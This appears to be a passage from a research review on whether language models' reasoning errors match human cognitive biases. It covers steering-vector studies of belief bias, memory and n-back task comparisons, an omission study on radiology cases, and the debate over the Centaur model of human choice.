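Liu and colleagues had reasons to expect less of a match on the other tasks. Models know a lot about formal logic, can reread every fact about the flats instead of remembering it, and have never tilted a cup. These reasons are sensible, but they make the theory harder to test, because it can explain either a match or a mismatch by whether models share the relevant human limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the tasks might be responsible for some of the mismatches, and they say they aren't claiming that people and models work in the same way.

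The human results are also uncertain. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an attempt by 31 laboratories to repeat the original face experiment. When people described a face immediately after seeing it, their correct identifications fell by 4 percentage points, compared with 22 to 25 in the original experiments. With the original timing, the drop was nearly as large as the original one. Liu and colleagues gave the models no distracting task between seeing a face and choosing it, so it is unclear which human result GPT-4o's 13-point drop should match.

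Removing a cause this way is also imprecise, because asking a model to reason step by step lengthens its answer, gives it more text to refer back to, and may change which examples it relies on. A similar request could therefore worsen performance in people and models for different reasons. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the comparison to social biases and reported important limits to the idea that one kind of learning explains all these effects.

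### Changing the network from inside

Researchers can test a proposed cause most directly by altering the network's internal state and observing what happens to its answers. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, did this for belief bias in ten models. At each layer of a network, the state is a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists over the arguments that a model judged valid, and subtracted the average over those it judged invalid:

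*v*(validity) = mean state for "valid" − mean state for "invalid"

Adding this difference to the network's state pushes the model towards answering "valid". They calculated a corresponding difference for plausibility while the model judged whether single statements, such as "some dogs are cats", were true or false. The two differences were alike, with an average similarity between 0.53 and 0.64 in the two models they examined most closely, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity between validity and two control concepts was much lower, from −0.17 to 0.13.

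When Bertolazzi and colleagues added the plausibility difference while a model was judging an argument, they could change its verdict from invalid to valid. Models with more similar plausibility and validity directions also had a stronger belief bias. Separating the directions reduced the bias and made the models more accurate. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) takes a related approach to reducing the bias.

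This is strong evidence that the models confuse "true" with "valid" because their internal codes for the two overlap. It does not show how the overlap arose. A network might acquire it by copying human arguments, or because true conclusions and good arguments often occur together in text.

Similar biases may also have different internal causes in different models. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, studied anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. They put a number in a sentence about a slot machine and placed that sentence before a factual question. The number shifted the answers of all four models tested, two Qwen and two Llama.

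To find where the number had its effect, the researchers ran each model on the same prompt without the number. They kept the activity from this run in a selected set of internal pathways and replaced all other activity with that from the run that included the number. If the model still answered as though it had not seen the number, the selected pathways carried most of the effect. A small share of the pathways was enough to produce this result. Within each model, low and high numbers acted through nearly the same layers, but these were mostly middle and late layers in the Qwen models and earlier ones in the Llama models. A shared bias is therefore a poor guide to where in a network the bias arises. The difference in location doesn't prove a difference in procedure, though, because the two families might carry out the same steps at different depths.

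These experiments establish the cause of the error only in the models, because researchers can't add a plausibility vector to a person's brain. But they can suggest new experiments on people. In the models, the overlap between validity and plausibility worked in both directions, so adding the validity difference could make a model judge a false statement to be true. If people confuse validity and plausibility in the same way, they should find a false conclusion more believable after a valid argument from false premises than after an invalid argument from equally false premises.

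## When a language model takes a psychology experiment, what do its errors show?

Researchers can alter a model's internal state only if they have access to it, and many developers keep their leading models closed. An easier method, which works on any model, is to give the model the text of a psychology experiment, as if it were a volunteer, and compare its answers with people's.

### Errors that came and went

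Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave twelve well-known problems to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. One describes Linda, who is outspoken, bright and politically active, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is an active feminist. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People often choose it anyway, and so did GPT-3.

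Binz and Schulz counted an answer as human-like if it was either correct or a common human mistake. By that standard GPT-3 got twelve out of twelve, with six correct answers and six common mistakes. A flawless logician would also have got twelve out of twelve, so the total is weaker evidence than it sounds. The six mistakes are more informative, but GPT-3's training data may have included discussions of these problems.

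Small changes to the problems led GPT-3 to give answers that people would be unlikely to give. In a version of Wason's card puzzle, GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7 when the cards appeared in the order A, K, 4, 7, but it chose A and K when the order was 4, 7, A, K. Another problem said that 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green. When asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%.

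In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave 455 people and ten OpenAI models 200 new questions instead of famous ones. In 150 of the questions, simple arithmetic leads to a tempting wrong answer. For example, if something doubles every day and fills a space in 60 days, the space was half full on day 59, but many people say day 30.

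| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The other 50 questions contained a false assumption. For example, people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark tend to say two, although Noah built the Ark. People missed the false assumption 64% of the time and GPT-3-davinci-003 missed it 72% of the time. These rates are fairly close, but a later model, ChatGPT-4, answered 88% of the questions correctly.

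A fixed human-like limit doesn't explain this history well. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT-3.5 came from finetuning GPT-3-davinci-003 for chat, so the two are probably about the same size, yet the share of tempting answers fell from 80% to 15%. GPT-3-davinci-003 also improved when the prompt included worked examples, which don't change the network. Two examples raised its accuracy on one type of problem from 2% to 92%. The right answer to that type repeats a number from the question, so the model may have replaced one shortcut with another. But its accuracy on a type that needs some algebra also rose, from 0% to 78% after 30 examples.

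The newer models usually wrote out their steps, which might have helped them get around a limit, much as working on paper helps a person. Hagendorff and colleagues tested this by asking for the shortest possible answer with no explanation. ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before, and ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right.

People and GPT-3 could still have made this error for the same reason. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) removed the phrase "more than" from problems about the prices of two objects in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, an earlier version of the study. GPT-3 then got all of them right. Psychologists think the same phrase leads people to solve an easier problem than the one they were given. If GPT-3 did this too, it was a reasonable stand-in for people on that error, but only until OpenAI's next release.

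Models show other human-like errors less consistently. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reports that most of the wrong answers models gave to a set of reasoning problems were not the usual human mistakes. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did better than people on Wason's puzzle in almost every condition, but showed signs of the human tendency to judge how common a type of word is by how easily examples come to mind.

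### Fifty-four models and thirteen tasks

In *CogBattery*, the largest comparison of this kind, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned 13 classic psychology tasks into text and gave them to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They compared the models' results with data from experiments on people.

In a go/no-go task, the participant presses a button for one colour and holds back for any other. In a Stroop task, the participant names a colour while ignoring a word that may name a different colour. In a 2-back task, letters appear one at a time, and the participant says whether each matches the letter two places earlier. In a digit span task, the participant repeats a list of digits forwards or backwards.

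| Measure | People | Models | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Difference for the nine largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing on a no-go trial | 21.4% | 25.4% | 4.0 (−6.5 to 19.1) | −21.4 |
| Extra Stroop errors when word and colour conflict | 5.1 points | 37.1 points | 32.0 (24.7 to 44.8) | 4.3 |
| Saying "match" to an ordinary non-matching letter in 2-back | 7.1% | 32.8% | 25.7 (15.9 to 34.1) | 35.1 |
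| Drop in accuracy when repeating digits backwards | 4.7 points | 41.9 points | 37.2 (28.0 to 50.1) | 15.1 |

No group of models behaved like people on the go/no-go task, even though the average error rates were similar. The nine largest models never pressed by mistake, so the other 45 must have done so about 30% of the time. The interval is also wide, so the models' true average could be anywhere from about 15% to 40%. People usually press by mistake because they have got into a rhythm of responding quickly. The text version has no time pressure, so the models' errors must have had some other cause.

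The Stroop results are almost the reverse, because people and models had very different error rates but made a similar kind of mistake. When word and colour conflicted, people gave the word instead of the colour 4.2% of the time, which accounted for more than half of their errors. Models did so 37.6% of the time, making up about 84% of their errors. This similarity may be superficial, since people have to suppress a practised habit of reading, whereas a model receives both the word and the colour as text and has to work out which one the instructions mean.

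The 2-back task also included lures, letters that match one at a nearby but wrong position. Both people and models answered "match" to lures more often than to other non-matching letters. But the models also answered "match" to many of those other letters, and they did so for true matches only 4.8 percentage points more often than for lures, compared with 36.7 points for people. A researcher who checked only whether lures drew more errors would have judged the models human-like.

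The difficulty of a digit list also depends on different things for models and people. Models repeated nine digits forwards with 75.0% accuracy, compared with 32.7% for people. When repeating only three digits backwards, models were 61.1% accurate, compared with 96.1% for people.

Hou and colleagues didn't give the text versions to people, so some of these differences may come from the tasks rather than the participants. The models had no deadline, and earlier letters and digits stayed visible to them. A person with the same advantages would probably make almost no 2-back errors, which would widen that gap. The study also left out the leading closed models, so its results can't show how those models err.

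### Doing a different task

A model may also fail because it isn't doing the task the researcher intended. Gong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 got worse as the task went from 1-back to 3-back. They concluded that its working memory holds about three items, apparently much like a person's.

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and seven open models. They had each model name the two letters it was comparing before saying whether they were the same, so its answers showed which task it was doing.

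On 2-back, the weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B, named the right letter only 9% of the time. It almost always compared each letter with the one just before it, which is the 1-back task. If a person did that, a psychologist would explain the instructions again. A middling model, Gemma 2 27B, started out correctly but drifted towards 1-back about halfway through. It drifted more when the researchers filled in its earlier answers with 1-back responses. GPT-3.5's overall accuracy on 2-back was similar to Gemma's, at about 50%.

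The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99% of the time on 2-back and 93% on 3-back. After seeing examples of all the easier versions, it was right 72% of the time on 10-back. So language models don't all have a memory limit of about three items, and the human-like drop in scores came at least partly from confusion about the task.

The same confusion might explain some of the 2-back errors in *CogBattery*. Hou and colleagues found that the excess false matches remained among 32 models that could tell matches from non-matches better than chance. But 19 of those models scored below 60% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, so they may not have understood the task either.

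### Forgetting on request

Current models often remember too much to simulate people accurately. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits, while every model perfectly repeated lists of up to 20 digits.

The researchers then told the models to act like people with limited memories. Some models' digit scores moved closer to people's, but they made different mistakes. When a model got a list wrong, its answer had the right number of digits 87% of the time, compared with 55% for people. Models often reproduced a whole list with one or two wrong digits in the middle, which people rarely do. People tend to lose their place after one wrong digit, and get the next one wrong 71.2% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the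 models.

Another method forced models to forget by limiting them to four short notes on what they read and making them answer from the notes alone. This brought their scores closer to people's on many tasks, but the models tended to leave off the end of a digit list. After one wrong digit, the next was wrong 94.1% of the time. Both methods could bring the totals closer to people's, but they missed the human pattern in opposite directions.

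Wang and colleagues also showed GPT-5.4 five people's results on the same task, and this made its scores more human-like. Results from a different memory task made little difference. The model seems to have copied the particular mistakes in the examples. If the examples had given it something like a human memory limit, they should have helped on both tasks.

These differences matter if a school wants to use models to predict which lesson pupils will remember. The researchers tested such predictions with several versions of short biographies. Without special measures, the leading models predicted that readers would answer every question correctly. Even the best simulated reader identified the more memorable of two texts less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

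### The human effect without the human cause

In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) claims to have found a human-like error with a different cause. People who concentrate on one thing often miss another. In one experiment, about half of the viewers who were counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. In a later one, 83% of radiologists searching a scan for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added. The usual explanation is that attention is limited and the task uses it up. Shin argues that language models don't have this limit, but may still leave out dangerous findings that nobody asked about.

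The main experiment used 64 written radiology cases, made by combining eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight dangerous findings, such as air trapped under pressure in the chest. Shin gave each case to four models with three different instructions. An omission counted towards the effect only if the same model had reported the same finding when asked for everything significant, which rules out simple inability. The models mentioned the dangerous finding this often:

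| Model | Report all significant findings | Give a detailed work-up of the nodule | Report only the nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

In a second experiment, the models counted ribs in chest images to which Shin had added a yellow star or a faint disc. The two OpenAI models never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the four models mentioned it in 79% to 96% of cases. Shin points out that the omission rates, from 46% to 100%, resemble those in the gorilla experiments, but a range that wide would include almost any human omission rate above one half.

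One objection is that the models were only following instructions. Shin replies that people also miss the gorilla because of an instruction, so following instructions is how the effect arises in both people and models, not a rival explanation. This is a fair point about what triggers the omission, but it doesn't distinguish failing to notice something from failing to mention it. People who miss the gorilla are usually surprised to learn that it was there. Shin didn't ask the models afterward whether they had seen anything else. If they could immediately name the finding, their omission would be more like that of a colleague who answers only the question asked. The objection is strongest where the models were told to report only the nodule. The omissions are more worrying where the models were asked for a detailed work-up, because they were free to mention other findings.

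A further test supports Shin's view that the cause is different. If answering questions about the nodule uses up attention, more questions should lead to more omissions. But Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the dangerous finding in none of the cases when it had one question to answer and in 88% when it had three. Its replies to one question were very short, and longer replies had more room for other findings. The OpenAI models still omitted the finding even when their replies grew longer.

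The effect also varied among more capable models. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the finding in 96% of cases even when the instructions explicitly told it not to. GPT-5 never mentioned it when asked about the nodule, but it often used up its reasoning budget before answering, which left only nine usable comparisons for the work-up instruction.

The study has other weaknesses. It has a single author, and its 64 cases are combinations of the same few templates, so they provide less independent evidence than 64 real scans would. Two language models judged the answers, and both were also among the models tested. They agreed closely, but two models can make the same mistakes. Two of the twelve chest images were not X-rays, though removing them didn't change the direction of the results.

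### A less famous game

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) uses a game that models were less likely to have memorised. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. Asking for 20 guarantees 20 shekels, but 19 is better if the other player asks for 20, 18 is better if the other asks for 19, and so on.

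The researchers ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models and compared the results with those of 108 people. People typically asked for 17, which suggests they had thought three steps ahead. Most of the models asked for 19 or 20. GPT-3.5 did not, but its choices were more scattered than people's. None of the models matched the distribution of people's choices.

In one version of the game, a player who asks for less than 20 gives up the same amount whatever number they pick. People played this version much as they had the original, but GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet changed their choices markedly. GPT-4's stated reason for choosing 19 in the original was to avoid losses, but it didn't go lower when lower numbers no longer cost extra. Some of the Claude models' explanations reversed the bonus rule, giving the bonus to whoever asked for one shekel more.

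Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the "beauty contest", a better-known game that tests similar thinking. When Gao and colleagues asked the models to write out the instructions for both games, the models got the beauty contest right 75% to 100% of the time and the shekel game almost never. This suggests that memory of the beauty contest may have helped models in the earlier studies, although the games differ in other ways too.

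However, recognising an experiment doesn't always make a model behave like the people who took part in it. *HumanStudy-Bench (2026)* reports that two models usually recognised a well-known game about trust but didn't play it as people had. One of the two reproduced the results of a different study without recognising it. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal (2026)*, one classic effect appeared only when the experiment had its usual label, while another appeared with or without it. The influence of recognition varies so much that researchers need to check for it in each experiment.

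Finetuning GPT-4o on people's published choices and reasons made its choices statistically indistinguishable from theirs, but it had already seen the answers. Centaur, which learned from far more experiments, still played differently from people. A better test is whether a model can predict people's choices in versions of the game that it hasn't seen. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior (2026)* uses 596 versions to learn how people choose and another 884 to check the predictions.

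### When one word changes the meaning

Models had also matched people's moral judgements closely in one study, with a correlation of 0.95 across 464 short scenarios. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed the meaning of 30 of these scenarios by altering a few words, or sometimes one letter. They asked 374 people and four models to rate how ethical each action was, from −4 to 4.

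| Original action | Changed action | People's ratings | GPT-4o mini's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | ... to shave him | −2.94, then 0.48 | −3.90, then −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | ... rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60, then −1.35 | 3.86, then 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | ... rats | −2.78, then 1.24 | −3.96, then −1.59 |

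The correlations between people's and the models' ratings were 0.97 to 0.99 for the original scenarios, but only 0.46 to 0.64 for the changed ones. People's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o mini and 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B. The close match on the original scenarios was therefore a poor predictor of how the models would respond to new ones.

The gap was smaller for Llama, whose original and changed ratings correlated at 0.80, compared with 0.54 for people. That difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. But when they used the original ratings to predict the changed ones, separate formulas for Llama and people fitted significantly better than a shared one. None of the four models is a recent leading one, and a stronger model might respond more to the changed words.

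Models can also react to changes that shouldn't matter, as GPT-3 did when the cards appeared in a different order. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models (2025)* describes evidence that small changes in a prompt's format can greatly affect how well simulated answers match people's. A researcher who tries twenty prompts and reports the best match has much the same problem as the modellers who chose a step limit to fit people's picture naming.

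### A thousand runs of one participant

Suppose each person in a group gets three questions out of ten wrong, but different people miss different questions. A model that always misses the same three has the same error rate. Running the model 1,000 times would measure its errors very precisely but would not show how errors vary between people.

Simulated participants often vary less than people do. On the question about freeing wrongfully convicted prisoners, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 2.19 for people's ratings and 0.11 across ten runs of GPT-4o mini. *Using large language models to facilitate academic work in the psychological sciences* describes a "correct answer" effect, in which a model answers questions about politics or morality with almost no variation, as if each had one right answer.

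A common remedy is to tell the model to answer as a particular person. Gao and colleagues collected the age, income, education, religion and other details of 143 Americans who had played the shekel game, and gave them to the models. The models' choices became no more varied and no more like people's. More detailed descriptions might work better, but a few facts about a person are not enough to recreate how that person plays.

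### Good predictions of people

Models can still predict some human results well. *This human study did not involve human subjects (2026)* describes a test of GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments, including some that hadn't been published. The effects it predicted correlated with the effects on people at about 0.85 to 0.94. Such predictions could help a researcher decide which experiments to run. They are less reliable for deciding whether an effect exists because, as *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments (2026)* points out, models often show larger effects than people do and significant effects where the original studies found none.

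*CogGym (2026)* uses a fair baseline for a model, a second group of people who repeat the experiment. In one experiment, the second group's average answers accounted for 97% of the variance in the first group's, and those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 95%. In another, the figures were 79% and 39%. The model therefore predicted the first group's answers nearly as well as new participants did in one experiment and much worse in the other, and nobody could have known which from the model's answers alone.

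*Reasoning as Pattern Matching (2026)* goes further and argues that people and models share mechanisms in everyday reasoning. Its evidence includes people and models failing oddly on the same individual questions, and a small model that often agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with one another. This is better evidence than a matching average. But people and models might find the same questions hard for different reasons, and *Representation Without Control (2026)* warns that a model may reproduce a human pattern just by reacting to the wording. Accurate prediction doesn't require a shared mechanism, since a teacher who knows a pupil's faulty method can predict the wrong answers without making the same mistakes.

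### What the experiments can establish about models

Many of these problems disappear when researchers are studying the model itself. They can compare a model's answers under two conditions and show that the condition made a difference without any human data. Many such comparisons are available from psychology, and some have revealed faults that an ordinary test would miss.

*CogBattery* includes a task in which the participant bets one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet, including one that got 86.7% of the answers right. Hou and colleagues then labelled the bets A and B and swapped the labels. Thirty of the 51 models they retested chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever amount it stood for. Those models' bets mostly reflected a preference for a letter and revealed little about confidence.

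The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, people's confidence ratings were higher for the right one about 71% of the time and the models' about 57%, compared with 50% by chance. But the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's ratings did. A developer can therefore better judge when one of these models is likely to be wrong by looking at those probabilities than by only asking how confident it is.

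Shin similarly tested a remedy for the missing findings. GPT-4o mini wrote narrow reports on 24 cases and omitted the dangerous finding every time. A second model then read each case and its report and looked for important omissions. It caught all 24 and raised three false alerts on 24 cases without a dangerous finding. A hospital could use that result even if the omissions have nothing in common with human inattention, but it would first need to repeat the test on real scans.

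Such results are specific to the model and instructions used. When Gao and colleagues repeated their game at different times, they found small but statistically significant changes in the models' choices. They recommend recording the exact model version, date and prompt, and repeating the experiment with different wording and in other languages.

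## Does a model trained to predict human choices choose as people do?

Most of the models in these experiments learned from general text. Centaur, which Gao and colleagues tested on the shekel game, also learned from people's recorded choices in psychology experiments. If this training gave Centaur something like people's ways of deciding, it should make the mistakes people make, and for similar reasons. But it could predict people well and still be a poor stand-in for them if it learned only which choices tend to follow which.

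### Ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) described Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They gathered the results of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. In one game, the text describes a tree, records whether the person pressed the key to plant or reject it, and gives the resulting points. They then finetuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to predict each choice from the text before it.

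Before each choice, the model gives every option a probability. Its score for that choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the option the person chose. Its overall score is the average across choices, and lower is better. If the model gave 80% to one actual choice and 20% to the next, its scores would be 0.22 and 1.61, which average 0.92. Converting that average back gives a typical probability of 40%, so one confident mistake worsens the overall score a lot.

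Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They compared it with Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task. The table gives the scores, with the typical probabilities in brackets.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in the same experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
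| A familiar game with a new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| A familiar game with a third option | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logic questions | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The last three rows are harder tests because the training data didn't include those experiments. One replaced the spaceships in the story with magic carpets, one added a third option to a two-option game, and one tested logical reasoning, which no study in the training data covered. The specialised model did badly on the three-option game partly because it kept the settings that suited the two-option version.

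Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on things they hadn't trained it to predict. People usually respond more slowly when they are less sure what to choose, and Centaur's uncertainty predicted their response times better than Llama's did. Another test used brain scans of 94 people who had played the magic-carpet game or an abstract version of it in the scanner. Centaur's internal states predicted their brain activity better than Llama's did.

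Binz and colleagues concluded that a single model can capture human behaviour across many domains. They described turning their model, Centaur, into a unified theory of cognition as the next step. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist who had no part in the study, told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur was the first model to do all these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject".

### What earlier choices give away

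A model can predict people's choices well without any information about what they are choosing between. Suppose someone plays two slot machines for 100 rounds. The first machine pays out more often until round 50, and then the second one does. The player stays with the first machine for 55 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays the second for the last 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. It misses only the switch, the choice that shows the player has learned something.

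Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. They also point out that the comparison put the specialised models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such models to each person, but Binz and colleagues used the same settings for everyone. Centaur could pick up a person's habits, such as unusual caution or a preference for one key, from earlier in the session, which may explain some of its lead.

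Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how much of the task text Centaur needed to predict people's choices. They took the four tasks on which it had predicted people best and altered the text in three ways. One version left out the instructions. Another replaced them with an order to answer J every time. The third kept only the choices, as a string of key presses.

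Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks without the instructions, on all four with the order to answer J, and on two of the four when it had only the key presses. It did best on every task with the original text, so it was making some use of what the other versions left out. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial regularities in the data.

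The key-press result supports them best. With the trees and points removed, Centaur had no information about the task, yet on two tasks it predicted people's choices better than models that had that information. Beating a specialised model is therefore poor evidence that Centaur chooses for the reasons people do. Removing only the instructions shows less, because a person could probably work out the game from the remaining text, which still describes each tree, the key pressed and the points won.

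The order to answer J is also harder to interpret than it seems, because the choices in the text came from people who never received it. The text therefore shows a participant repeatedly disobeying the order, and a good model should predict that someone who has ignored an order ten times will ignore it again. A fairer test would use only the first choice, before anything in the text contradicts the order.

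In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu ran a similar check and also tried hiding earlier choices instead of the task. Centaur could beat specialised models without the task in the text, but it did worse than them on other tasks when it couldn't see earlier choices. Xie and Zhu argue that much of its advantage comes from the way one choice depends on the last.

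Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that Liu and Ding had not refuted the wider programme. He noted that they had tested only four tasks and that Centaur still did best with the full text. But he thought they had done enough "to shift the burden of proof". Liu and Ding also say their results don't invalidate the general approach. Centaur's developers had not answered Live Science's questions when it published the article.

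The article adds that Liu and Ding didn't address Centaur's success with new people and new tasks. But that success doesn't rule out a shortcut, since people repeat their choices in many different games, and a model that has learned this can use it in a game it wasn't trained on. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) is more favourable, and credits Centaur with transferring regularities of human behaviour from one task to another. Centaur could be doing this and still be using a shortcut, because the tendency to repeat choices is one of those regularities.

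The newer model *Cross-Centaur* (2026) predicts what a person will do in one task from what the same person did in a different one, which is meant to capture more than habits within a single game. In all four groups of tasks, it predicted choices better from an original record than from a shuffled one, by between about 0.01 and 0.07 on the scale in the table above. Any information that carries over between tasks therefore appears to be modest.

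### Letting Centaur play alone

When Centaur predicts a real person's choices, it can use the choices that person has already made. If Centaur predicts a switch too late, the switch soon appears in the text, and the next prediction can take it into account. A model standing in for a person has to continue from its own choices and their results, so a small difference from human behaviour can grow.

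Binz and colleagues accepted that this is a stronger test and ran Centaur this way in three experiments. One was the horizon task, in which people learn a little about two slot machines and then have either one free play or six. With six plays, trying the less familiar machine makes sense because people can use what they learn in later plays. Centaur's average reward was 54.1, close to people's 52.8, and it explored the less familiar machine to a similar degree.

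A second experiment can distinguish two ways of learning. Suppose one spaceship usually flies to a red planet but, by a rare accident, takes the player to a green one, where there is treasure. Someone who repeats rewarded choices will choose the same ship again. Someone who thinks about the routes will choose the other ship, because it usually flies to the green planet. People differ in how much they do each, and separate runs of Centaur differed in much the same way, so the match extends beyond averages. Most simulated participants have not matched people this closely.

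Namazova and colleagues obtained less favourable results. In their version of the horizon task, Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did. But when it played alone, it didn't respond to the number of plays left as people do, and its choices didn't improve over the six plays as people's did. Both teams' results could be correct, because they used different measures and a model can earn about the same total as people while making its good and bad choices at different points in the game.

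Another test used a slot-machine game in which the better machine changed halfway through. In some runs, Centaur never switched machines. Llama without the extra training predicted choices less well than Centaur but switched more convincingly when it played alone. The comparison data for this game came from a simple learning formula, not from people, so the game is weaker evidence about human behaviour than the horizon task.

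Their last task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Centaur's training data. Participants work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. People sometimes keep using the old rule after it has changed, or lose track of a rule that still applies. Centaur made both errors substantially more often than people did.

Other critics found that Centaur lacks some ordinary human limits. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that it could recall far too many digits and gave superhuman reaction times. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that it behaves in wildly implausible ways when researchers make simple changes to an experiment or give it absurd instructions. They consider the collection of experiments valuable, but say that Binz and colleagues never put the model through severe tests.

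### Can a good predictor become a theory?

Some objections would remain even if Centaur passed all these tests. Orr and colleagues argue that a theory of cognition has to state mechanisms, such as how a memory fades or a reward strengthens an action. Soar and ACT-R, two long-running attempts at a general model of the mind, do this, but Centaur only estimates the next piece of text, whatever the experiment is about. They call the result a "unified model of behavior *sans* cognition" and see no way to develop it into a theory. Olivia Guest told The New York Times that prediction here was "a red herring", and her work with Andrea Martin warned against inferring mechanisms from matching behaviour.

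Binz and colleagues' best answer is an example in the original paper, in which Centaur helped them find an explanation that people can read. Participants had chosen between two products, each rated by four experts who differed in reliability. Given these choices, the model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating to break a tie.

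Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule. Binz and colleagues therefore examined the choices where its advantage was largest, and found that people sometimes preferred a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So they mixed the two parts of the rule. One part counts each positive rating as 1. The other counts them as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from the most reliable expert to the least. Suppose the best expert likes product A and the two worst like product B. On a simple count, B wins by 2 to 1. Someone who gives 80% of the weight to reliability scores them like this:

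A = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1

B = 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.125) + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7

This person would usually choose A. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, the original rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the mixed rule 71.7. The mixed rule still needs a test on new people, because Binz and colleagues fitted it to the same choices that had suggested it. Orr and colleagues are right that Centaur isn't a theory, but it can lead to one. Here it showed how much the original rule left unexplained, which helped Binz and colleagues find the mixed rule, a possible explanation that psychologists can test.

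A second critique concerns what people infer from Centaur's success. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) describe an "ascription fallacy", in which someone sees a machine perform like a human and assumes it uses the same mechanism people do. In Pylyshyn's terms, this mistakes weak equivalence for strong equivalence.

They also accept that no model can copy everything about a person, so they rate systems by degree. They consider how closely a system's structure follows that of the mind, how many tasks it covers, and how well its performance matches people's.

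In experiments on the spaceship task, other language models that had no training on it but could look up a description of how it works predicted people's choices nearly as well as Centaur did. Some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models without Centaur's training could also agree closely with brain activity. If models with different training get similar results, those results give little reason to believe that Centaur in particular has acquired human mechanisms.

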